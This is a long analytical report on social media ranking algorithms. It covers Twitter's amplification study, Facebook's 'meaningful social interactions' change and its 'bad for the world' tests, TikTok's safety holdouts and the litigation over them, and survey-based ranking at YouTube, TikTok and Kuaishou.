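Researchers at Twitter had an excellent experiment and still couldn't explain its result. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, which the company released in October 2021, Ferenc Huszár and co-authors compared users of the ranked feed with a group that Twitter had long kept on a chronological feed. They measured how much ranking increased the reach of tweets by elected politicians. In every country they studied except Germany, seven in all, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of the Conservatives by 167% and of the Liberals by 43%.

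Twitter's ranking clearly caused the difference in reach, but the experiment switched the whole ranking on or off, so it couldn't identify which part was responsible. Conservative politicians might have written tweets that drew more replies, their supporters might have been more active, or their opponents might have argued with them more. Twitter said the reason was much harder to establish because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

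Cunningham notes that the tilt towards right-wing parties did not hold for individual politicians, which makes the result harder still to interpret. Both findings can be true because the study counted how many users saw at least one tweet from a party. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each party has two politicians, and each politician reaches 10% of users without the ranking and 20% with it.

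| | Reach without ranking | Reach with ranking | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician, in either party | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Party A (same audience without ranking, separate audiences with it) | 10% | 40% | 300% |
| Party B (separate audiences without ranking, same audience with it) | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The ranking doubles every politician's reach, but it quadruples one party's combined reach and leaves the other's unchanged. An engineer looking for code that favours Party A's members would find none, because the difference comes from which politicians' audiences overlap.

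In Krass's *Transparency*, a report on a 2022 conference at MIT, the Wharton professor Kartik Hosanagar says he doesn't question Twitter's results, but that the public can't know what else a company has found because such studies go through internal approval. Daphne Keller of Stanford doubted that anyone could measure what recommendation engines amplify without knowing the baseline. Twitter did have a baseline in its chronological feed, but that feed isn't neutral because it favours whoever posts most often.

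### Whether neural rankers are harder to trace

Since then, platforms have replaced many hand-built parts of their rankers with large neural networks. X's January 2026 release describes a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, that predicts what a user will do from the sequence of their past actions. X says it removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every signal an engineer had defined in advance, such as how often a user likes a particular author's posts.

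This makes it harder to trace why a model made a particular prediction. When a model used named signals, an engineer could remove one and see whether the predicted chance of a reply changed. A network that has learned its own patterns from raw histories has no list of named signals to test this way. But X still multiplies the network's predictions by explicit weights and adds them up, so staff can see that a post ranked highly because of a predicted reply, even if they can't easily see why the network predicted one.

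In other ways, the new design could make causes easier to trace. It has fewer rules written by different teams, and an engineer can delete part of someone's history, run the same request again and compare the two feeds. Better labels for posts also help. TechSpot reports that Meta has begun using its Muse language models to classify posts by topic and tone, which would let analysts check whether a ranking change had increased the share of angry posts.

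No public evidence shows whether engineers now need more or less time to find a fault. Working out how months of ranked posts affect the people who read them is harder, and the type of model makes little difference. Staff couldn't work it out by reading the old formulas either.

### What teams and investors reward

The goals that employees are paid to meet, rather than complexity, help explain why a company would ignore what it can see.

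Senator Chris Coons asked Facebook to list the metrics it used to set performance and pay goals for its product teams, particularly the teams working on the News Feed. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, had testified in April 2021 that Facebook judged teams by numbers such as sessions and growth in seven-day active users. He also said the company had briefly tried goals based on social impact, then abandoned them.

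Meta's reply, dated February 2023, contains no list. In it, Meta describes its evaluation of employees as "holistic" and not dependent on any single metric, and says their goals include safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content. Meta adds that a team that raised both engagement and problematic content would not count as successful. When asked whether Harris was right, and why Facebook had dropped the experiment he described, Meta referred back to the same answer, neither confirming nor denying his testimony.

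Cunningham's explanation for short-term engagement targets is that engagement is easier to measure, so companies could choose them without bad intentions. The targets still affect what employees learn, because an engineer with a half-year goal for sessions has little reason to spend three months on a survey that might produce evidence against her own launch.

Meta gave investors the same kind of number in July 2026. Besides the 0.15% rise in sessions, it reported more reshares and said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram feeds was less than a day old, more than double the share a year before. The rise in sessions amounts to 15 extra visits for every 10,000, which across all of Instagram is a great many visits and worth reporting to shareholders. TechSpot quoted this figure but described it as a sharp increase in time spent, which it doesn't measure. Session counts also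 don't measure whether users were glad they visited, and a company that gave up some sessions to improve satisfaction would have to explain the loss with much weaker numbers.

Companies also spend money on things that do little to raise usage. Cunningham writes that platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on moderating content, although the effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less. They do this partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators press them to.

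### Avoiding judgements of quality

Cunningham gives two reasons why platforms have been slow to improve the quality of what they rank. The first is that deciding whether a post is good is open-ended and hard to validate, while predicting engagement is a well-defined technical problem with a record of success. The second is that judging quality means taking sides on politically delicate issues. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting people help choose its list of "trending" topics, the company shut down many projects that relied on human judgement and replaced them with automatic systems.

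Platforms want fewer abusive and politically extreme posts. According to Cunningham, they often penalise a pattern of engagement that tends to accompany such posts, like a certain type of sharing, instead of the posts themselves. He finds this odd, because a model trained to recognise the unwanted posts directly, with the sharing pattern as one of its inputs, would be more accurate. But the indirect method lets companies avoid appearing to judge what people say.

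He also sees this reluctance in how the industry defines its terms. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition assumes that rudeness drives users away, though often they don't mind it, or at least they keep coming back. A platform that relies on this assumption can remove rude comments in the name of its users without testing whether they mind.

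An incentive to keep harms out of written records makes a complex system even harder to understand. If a rule exists to reduce hate speech but its documentation mentions only a pattern of sharing, an engineer who inherits it three years later may not know its purpose or what to check before removing it.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In 2020 Facebook surveyed users on whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were more likely than average to be "bad for the world" and less likely to be good for it.

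In November 2020, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times that a Facebook team had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. The team named it "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. When the team ranked those posts lower, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary.

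The team then tried a weaker version, which lowered more posts in the ranking, but by less. It left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

Facebook had measured what users thought of the posts, how much of the content each version removed and how each version affected visits, so it can't blame complexity for its choice. Of the two versions, it launched the one that did less for users' stated preferences but didn't reduce visits. That version still improved on the old feed by the same survey measure, so Facebook didn't ignore the finding entirely.

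Facebook didn't know how long the drop in sessions would last. The stronger version of "P(Bad for the World)" might have benefited Facebook later, as its rules against clickbait and ad farms did, or the loss might have been permanent. A company that cared only about retention would have had reason to keep a group of users on the stronger version to find out, but the Times account doesn't mention such a group.

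Some employees also wanted to keep the greater weight that Facebook had given to the quality of news publishers after the presidential election. Executives said they had always intended this measure to be temporary. Meta repeated this in its answers to the Senate and said it could use the measure again if needed.

### Project Mercury

Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Meta had allegedly dropped a study because of its result, citing a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on "Project Mercury", a study of what happens when people deactivate Facebook. Those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

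The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped further work and said internally that negative media coverage of the company had tainted the results. The filing quotes a researcher who disagreed, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another employee who compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

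Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, and that this didn't show what effect using Facebook has. He also said the plaintiffs had quoted selectively and that the full record would show a decade of work to protect teenagers.

The objection has some merit. People know when they have deactivated an account, and researchers cannot use a placebo, so some participants who expect to feel better will say they do. But every deactivation experiment has this problem, including the published ones that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, and researchers can reduce it, for instance by asking participants beforehand what they expect. The company could have reduced it in a second study, so it is a weak reason for not running one.

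The result would also have been a poor guide to ranking even if it was sound. Deactivation removes friends' messages, notifications and like counts along with the ranked feed, so it can't show which of them lowers people's mood. And because everyone else stays on the platform, a participation trap could hide part of the benefit of leaving.

The evidence for the study and the staff messages comes from documents quoted in a filing. Meta's motive for ending the study is disputed, and the size of the effect on users in general remains uncertain.

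### The TikTok users who did not get a safety fix

A holdout is the best tool for measuring lasting effects, but it requires keeping the change from some users. When the change is a safeguard, this can leave those users unprotected, as a 2026 dispute over TikTok showed.

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a confidential TikTok document. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful material on a single theme, but it kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. According to Bloomberg, the company wanted to learn whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people kept using the app.

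One of the 15 million was a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. About 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. According to the review, the protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

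These figures don't establish that the missing safeguard caused his death, because nobody knows what his feed would have looked like with it or what he would have done. The figures do show that removing every video that broke the rules would have left most of his feed unchanged, which is why TikTok needed a limit on repetition.

*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) quotes a statement TikTok gave Bloomberg about its investment in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. The statement doesn't address the experiment or the 73% of videos that broke no rules. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), TikTok has confirmed in court that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on "the original experience". It denies that this makes the platform less safe for those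 users. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, argues in her lawsuit that it does.

The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. The people in the holdout lost nothing they had the day before the launch, but they lacked a protection that TikTok had already built and given to the other 90% of users. A medical trial can justify withholding a treatment when doctors don't know whether it works. TikTok might have made that argument if it had designed the experiment to find out whether the fix protected people. The argument is much harder to make if, as Bloomberg reported, the experiment was designed to measure how much protecting them would reduce usage.

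The size of the group fits that purpose. If the standard deviation of usage again equals its average, about 157,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 1% change. Detecting a 0.1% change takes about 15.7 million, close to the number TikTok held back. A company willing to accept a less precise estimate of usage could have exposed around one hundredth as many people. It could also have left out minors, watched for users whose feeds had filled with one dark theme, and given them the fix at once.

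James's updated complaint, which a judge unsealed in October 2026, describes another set of tests. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that they involved "Algo Refresh", a tool that was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. The lawsuit alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users who tried to turn it on, including children, a version that did nothing, then compared them with people who got the working tool to see how long each group stayed and what happened to advertising revenue. A product manager had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that."

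Such a group has a statistical purpose. People who ask for a reset are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so they can be compared fairly only with others who also asked. But TikTok could have told some of them that the tool would be available in two weeks, and compared the groups until then. If the allegation is true, the Algo Refresh users had tried to protect themselves and wrongly believed they had succeeded, whereas users in the 2021 holdout had asked for nothing and didn't know what they were missing. TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in practice.

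A ban on all safety holdouts would lead platforms to launch every safeguard to everyone at once, which would make it hard to tell which ones worked.

### The risk of writing things down

The TikTok review and the Mercury messages became public because employees had written them down. Bloomberg reported that TikTok compiled its 14-page review in March 2023, more than a year after the boy's death and only after journalists had asked about teenagers' safety. The review was under court seal when Bloomberg described it.

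The sums at stake are large. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 47 states that it had designed addictive features and hidden their harms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) put the settlement at $17 billion, about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Later that day, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (Associated Press, 2026) put the total at up to $18 billion. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million.

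A manager who sees a colleague's frank message quoted in a complaint may decide not to commission the next study, or to discuss its findings by telephone. This gives companies a motive to avoid research or written records, but it doesn't prove that any company has acted on it. Meta's confidentiality rules also limit what outsiders hear. The company told the Senate that all employees sign agreements to protect confidential information and that its severance agreements generally forbid disparaging the company. It also said that none of these agreements prevents anyone from reporting violations of the law. Laws that now require some platforms to assess their own risks partly reverse the incentive to avoid research, because they make it risky to have no findings.

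Settlements also limit disclosure. Meta's settlement ended the trial in its second week, after Instagram head Adam Mosseri had begun to testify and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to. The jury reached no verdict on what the internal documents showed. Lawyers cited in The Information's *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* doubt that the deal will help Meta much in its remaining cases, so more documents may still come out.

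Carville and Mekelburg report that $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement payment depends on whether TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, commit to similar changes and make comparable contributions. This condition suggests that Meta sees a risk in acting alone, since a company that limits teenagers' time on its app may send them to a competitor's. That risk gives every platform a reason to wait for the others.

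### "They cannot know" and "they knew"

The evidence supports each of these statements for different kinds of knowledge, but companies and their critics often argue as if one of them had to be true of every kind.

Nobody at these companies knows which weights would maximise retention. Twitter's researchers published an embarrassing result without explaining it, and they had no obvious reason to withhold an explanation if they had one. The companies probably don't know how ranking affects the average user's well-being in the long term either, because their surveys are too noisy and their experiments miss effects that spread from one user to another.

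Companies know much more about what people see and what they think of it than about how it affects them. Facebook knew that its most widely seen posts were disproportionately ones that users considered bad for the world. TikTok knew enough about repetitive harmful content to build a fix for it. Other warnings involved neither ranking nor difficult statistics. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes court records in which employees reported that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay for. One executive wrote of having struggled for months with "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough", a disagreement about priorities among people who had the same facts.

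Published statistics can conceal such knowledge. A Kentucky complaint described in the Associated Press's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) alleges that TikTok internally called some of the moderation metrics it had publicised "largely misleading". Meta publishes the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, which for hate speech was about 0.02% in the third quarter of 2022. When Senator Coons asked for a finer breakdown, Meta replied that more detailed measurements may often be less accurate. This is a fair point about sampling, but a small group of users could see hate speech every day even if the average is two views in 10,000.

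The internal documents that become public are a biased sample. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging sentences from millions of pages, and companies release the studies that suit them. A message from a worried employee also doesn't show that the worry was correct. Outsiders can't tell how typical the published examples are until a court or an independent researcher sees a full set of results, including the studies that found nothing.

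Even so, uncertainty about causes is a weaker defence than it seems, because platforms launch thousands of changes based on a week or two of clicks, without knowing their long-term effects. A company that acts on such evidence when engagement rises can't reasonably demand proof of lasting harm before it acts on a warning. Some useful measurements also don't require knowing what causes harm. After a boy died, TikTok found that more than four fifths of the videos in his feed were about distress or broke its rules, and it could have run the same count on the feeds of living users.

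## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's News Feed product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. The company built a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, to track progress. This change is the best-documented attempt by a platform to replace one ranking goal with a better one, because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021.

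### Two reasons for the change

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. It would also rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers and businesses. Pages whose posts drew few comments could expect to lose the most reach. Facebook told publishers from the start, in a letter printed in Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’*, that comments, shares and messages would count for more than likes.

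Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research that linked well-being to contact with other people, which he contrasted with passively watching videos. According to WBGO's *We're Spending Less Time On Facebook, And Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), he wrote that "helping people connect is more important than maximizing the time they spend" on the site. He also gave the business reason that people put up with more advertisements when they are interacting. Time on Facebook had fallen by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, but that drop followed earlier changes, including one to video recommendations, so it isn't evidence of MSI's effects.

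Inside the company, staff discussed a more urgent motive, the fear that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why", as one data scientist later put it, though they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

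Facebook probably wanted both to benefit users and to keep them active. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives conflict only when an interaction keeps people active without doing them any good, and the new score could not identify such interactions.

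### How Facebook set the points

Facebook built the first version of the change in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the internal documents. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to see how much feedback led people to post again.

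| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had about five or more different words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

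These rules could favour a quarrel over a friend's good news, as two invented posts show. A friend's post about a new job gets 40 likes and four long comments from friends, which earn 160 points if the multiplier for friends is 1. A political article gets 30 long comments from strangers insulting each other, which earn 270 points (30 comments × 30 points × the 0.3 multiplier for strangers).

These points measured interactions that had already happened. According to Narayanan's explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook ranked posts by applying such weights to predicted interactions and adjusting the result for how close the viewer was to the person posting. He interprets that adjustment as a deliberate limit on engagement, since a model trained to predict reactions would otherwise have learned how much weight to give closeness.

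Another part of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it spread through a chain of reshares. Suppose Facebook predicts a 1% chance that Ana will write a long comment on a post, which is worth 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. It also predicts a 2% chance that she will reshare the post, and that her reshare would lead to ten long comments from other people. In a simple version of the calculation, this adds 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points. The post would rank highly in Ana's feed mostly because of what other people might do after she reshared it.

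### What Facebook measured

The change helped the business at first. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found a slower decline in comments and, for the most part, more people using Facebook each day. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that also found gains in daily use and revenue during 2018, but it found that time spent looking at the News Feed rose too. The findings on time spent may differ because they come from different tests, or because people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook.

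The gains were uneven, and some faded quickly. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was showing more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that raising meaningful social interactions (MSI) no longer increased sessions.

Facebook also kept a holdout group of users on the earlier ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that MSI ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 20% of users would have given that rating anyway, this is one extra person in every thousand. The change was meant to bring people closer to their friends, but its effects on whether people found the feed relevant, or thought it showed them people who were important to them, were barely significant or not significant.

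The survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being also tested MSI, by comparing users of the new ranking with a six-month holdout. The sample was large enough to show that any direct benefit to the average user's well-being over those six months was very small. If half the respondents were in the holdout and the two averages were equal, the survey would rule out an average effect larger than about 0.012 standard deviations. With a tenth in the holdout, the limit would be about 0.02.

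When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined. This could be consistent with the small gain in satisfaction. If publishers had begun to write angrier posts, users in the holdout would have seen them too, so a comparison between the two groups would miss much of the damage. Repeated surveys could detect it, but they would also reflect everything else that happened that year, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

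### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

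Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. Provocative stories may attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other, but the cause makes little difference to an editor deciding what to publish next.

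Political parties told Facebook that the change had made their campaigning more negative. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties described being trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

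Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate about itself. Data from outside the parties is only suggestive. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but that period began before the ranking change, and the clashes could explain the rise. A study of local American party pages, covered in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, provides a better comparison. By autumn 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter, so Republican posts had not simply become more popular everywhere. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said the timing matched Facebook's change, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

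### Reshares and the slow revision

Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Because people may like to reshare such material however it is ranked, tests of a changed ranking provided stronger evidence of the ranking's effect. When Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for political and health information, false content spread less, and the company adopted the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

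Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other posts. After presenting the proposal to Zuckerberg in April 2020, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Limiting the fix to two categories also had a practical flaw, because it could only apply to posts that software recognised as political or health-related. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, acknowledges that the political classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. The note describes a month-long test planned for most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. For one group of users, Facebook would remove predicted downstream sharing from the ranking of posts on all subjects. For other groups, it would slow fast-moving reshares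 or lower the ranking of posts that had passed through a chain of at least two reshares.

In 2020 Facebook also cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he says nobody outside the company can confirm it. The "angry" reaction originally had a weight of five, like the other emojis. By 2020 its weight had fallen to 1.5, and Facebook planned to reduce it to zero that autumn. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

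In 2021 Facebook went further with political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying it removed "all weight" given to predicted comments and shares when ranking them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

### What went wrong, and when

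Facebook could have caught its mistaken choice of proxy before launch. Its survey asked whose feedback people valued and in what form. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document describing the survey doesn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments. A five-word insult could therefore earn the same 30 points as a message of condolence. Facebook also gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words added, although many users had said reshares of their posts meant little to them. Part of the reason may be that staff were also looking for feedback that would get people to post more, which is a different goal from finding feedback people value.

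The publishers' response was harder to predict with experiments. Facebook says it ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, but neither those tests nor the later holdout could isolate this response. Facebook could still have looked for it by tracking the tone of publishers' posts each month, or by checking how many of the comments it counted as meaningful were hostile. Both would have been easier than detecting a change in well-being.

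From late 2018, Facebook's own decisions were increasingly to blame. Its researchers had described the incentive by November of that year, and in April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of posts that reach people with no connection to the original author. Facebook took about another year to change the ranking of political and health posts, and longer for everything else. The condition Stepanov reported made a broader fix unlikely, because angry comments counted towards MSI. A change that reduced them would tend to lower the score, and Facebook would count that against the change, even though the score was a flawed measure of meaningful interaction.

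A rule that limited reshares regardless of content would also have reduced the reach of useful posts, such as appeals for missing children and news of local floods. Backstrom's general defence was that people will exploit any ranking system to some extent, which is why Facebook employs a team to find and limit the damage. This is a fair account of the launch, but it explains the delay less convincingly, since that team had found the problem and proposed a remedy.

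Facebook also disputed how much had changed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. In a statement quoted in FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the purpose was to encourage conversations between family and friends. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," it said, pointing out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. This is consistent with the 2020 election experiments, in which several feed changes had no measurable effect on individual users' polarisation. But in the statement the company did not address its researchers' narrower claim that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for divisive posts.

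### Facebook's goals since then

Facebook has since moved away from interaction between friends as its main public goal. As early as 2019, its ranking team thought improving the ranking of public content was a better way to increase sessions. In 2021 the company began trying to show people less political content, citing user surveys. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked users' reactions to news outlets' posts and found that news became less visible over those three years.

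In 2018, Zuckerberg presented less passive video as a sacrifice worth making for users' well-being, but by early 2026 Meta was presenting growth in video viewing as good news. The company now says that ranking helps people see the content "most valuable to them", which could mean either a cousin's wedding photos or a stranger's cooking video.

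## Ranking by what users say: surveys, quality signals and controls

Facebook's survey on meaningful social interactions asked people about the feedback that posts received rather than the posts themselves. An item-level survey asks about one post or video, for example whether it was worth the user's time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper were already using models to predict users' answers to such questions.

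Surveys have an advantage over likes and comments because the platform chooses whom to ask. A small share of users produces most of the engagement on a typical platform, while a random survey reaches even people who never like or comment. A survey can also reveal why someone liked a post. A like on a photo of a singer at the Grammys could mean that the user enjoys the awards, the singer or her dress.

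### From a few answers to a score for every post

The platform first shows the question under a small random share of posts. It then trains a model on the answers, much as it trains models on clicks, to predict how any user would answer about any post. It adds this prediction to the value function as another term and runs an A/B test to compare the new ranking with the old one.

TikTok's version appears in a paper by its staff, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*. TikTok asks some viewers whether they liked a video and others whether it is appropriate for the platform. Viewers who object can pick a reason, such as sexual, hateful or spammy content. The model predicts the probability of each answer, and TikTok adds the predictions to the ranking score:

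score = w1·p(answer 1) + w2·p(answer 2) + ... + other scores

The next table adds such a term to the scores of the three invented posts from the earlier example, using the first set of engagement weights. The predicted probabilities that this user would call each post worth her time are also invented.

| Post | Engagement score | p(worth my time) | Total with survey weight 1 | Total with survey weight 2 |
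|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity teaser | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Political quarrel | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Repair lesson | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 2.14 |

With a weight of 1, the quarrel still ranks first, even though the user would probably regret it. The repair lesson ranks above it only when the weight exceeds about 1.5. The company still has to choose that weight, because the survey results can't show how much engagement a better answer is worth.

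Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views. Viewers click on fewer than 2% of these surveys, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If it trained one model on survey answers, clicks and watch times together, the model would learn little from the answers because there are so few of them.

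Its engineers therefore added a small set of parameters that learn only from survey answers. These parameters can use what the main model has learned without changing it. The main model then trains on pairs of videos, one that users found satisfying and one they didn't, and learns to score the satisfying one higher. Only the main model ranks videos for users, so the survey affects the feed through this training.

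### Who answers

Users who answer surveys differ from those who don't. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that about 2% of surveys on a large recommender system got a response, and response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. A model trained on the raw answers would learn mostly from satisfied users.

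The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Suppose a platform sends 50,000 surveys to frequent viewers and 50,000 to occasional ones:

| Viewers | Share who answer | Answers | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3% | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) |
| Occasional | 1% | 500 | 200 (40%) |

Of the 2,000 viewers who answered, 1,400 were satisfied, which gives an estimate of 70% for all viewers. Counting each occasional viewer's answer three times lowers the estimate to 60%, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their group.

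Google and TikTok both train a second model to predict the probability of a response, then weight each answer by one divided by that probability. At TikTok, this helped most with users who were reluctant to respond. Among the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer, the correction raised from 71% to about 86% the chance that the main model would give a disliked video a higher "dislike" score than another video. In Google's live test, the correction also reduced dissatisfying experiences, especially among users with low response rates.

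The correction can account only for differences that the platform records. If two viewers have identical histories and the annoyed one closes the survey, weighting cannot recover her answer. Survey timing can also leave gaps. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it gets no answers about videos that people skip at once.

### How accurate the predictions are

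One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, and said it could do better in some cases. If we assume for simplicity that the predicted and actual answers are jointly normal, a model with a correlation of 0.2 would pick the better of two random posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A feed can choose from more than two posts, though. If the platform showed only the 10% of posts with the highest predicted ratings, their average rating would be about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all posts. That is a useful improvement across billions of views, even though the model is often wrong about what one person thinks of one post. Some of the error comes from the survey answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may tap an option at random, which no model can predict.

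Several platforms at the workshop had found that a model's accuracy also varied by user and by subject, such as cats or politics. A platform can respond by collecting more survey answers where the model performs badly. In 2019, Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether a comment was of high or low quality. Its internal documents say that models based on such surveys did perform well in languages other than English.

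The wording of a question can change what it measures. Participants often got different results when they asked users "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make people angry. Someone who won't admit to being provoked may still say that others would be. Users also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world, as they should, but a company then has to decide which answer to rank by.

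Many users rate nearly everything four or five out of five. A mildly amusing clip and the best video of the month can both be "worth your time". YouTube has tried to spread out the answers by offering mostly degrees of praise, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

### The surveys behind YouTube and Facebook Reels

YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and asks why if the rating is very high or low. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and has trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who don't respond. YouTube's current *Recommendations* page still lists satisfaction surveys among its signals, alongside viewing habits, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Todd Beaupré as saying the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're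 spending", as well as what they do.

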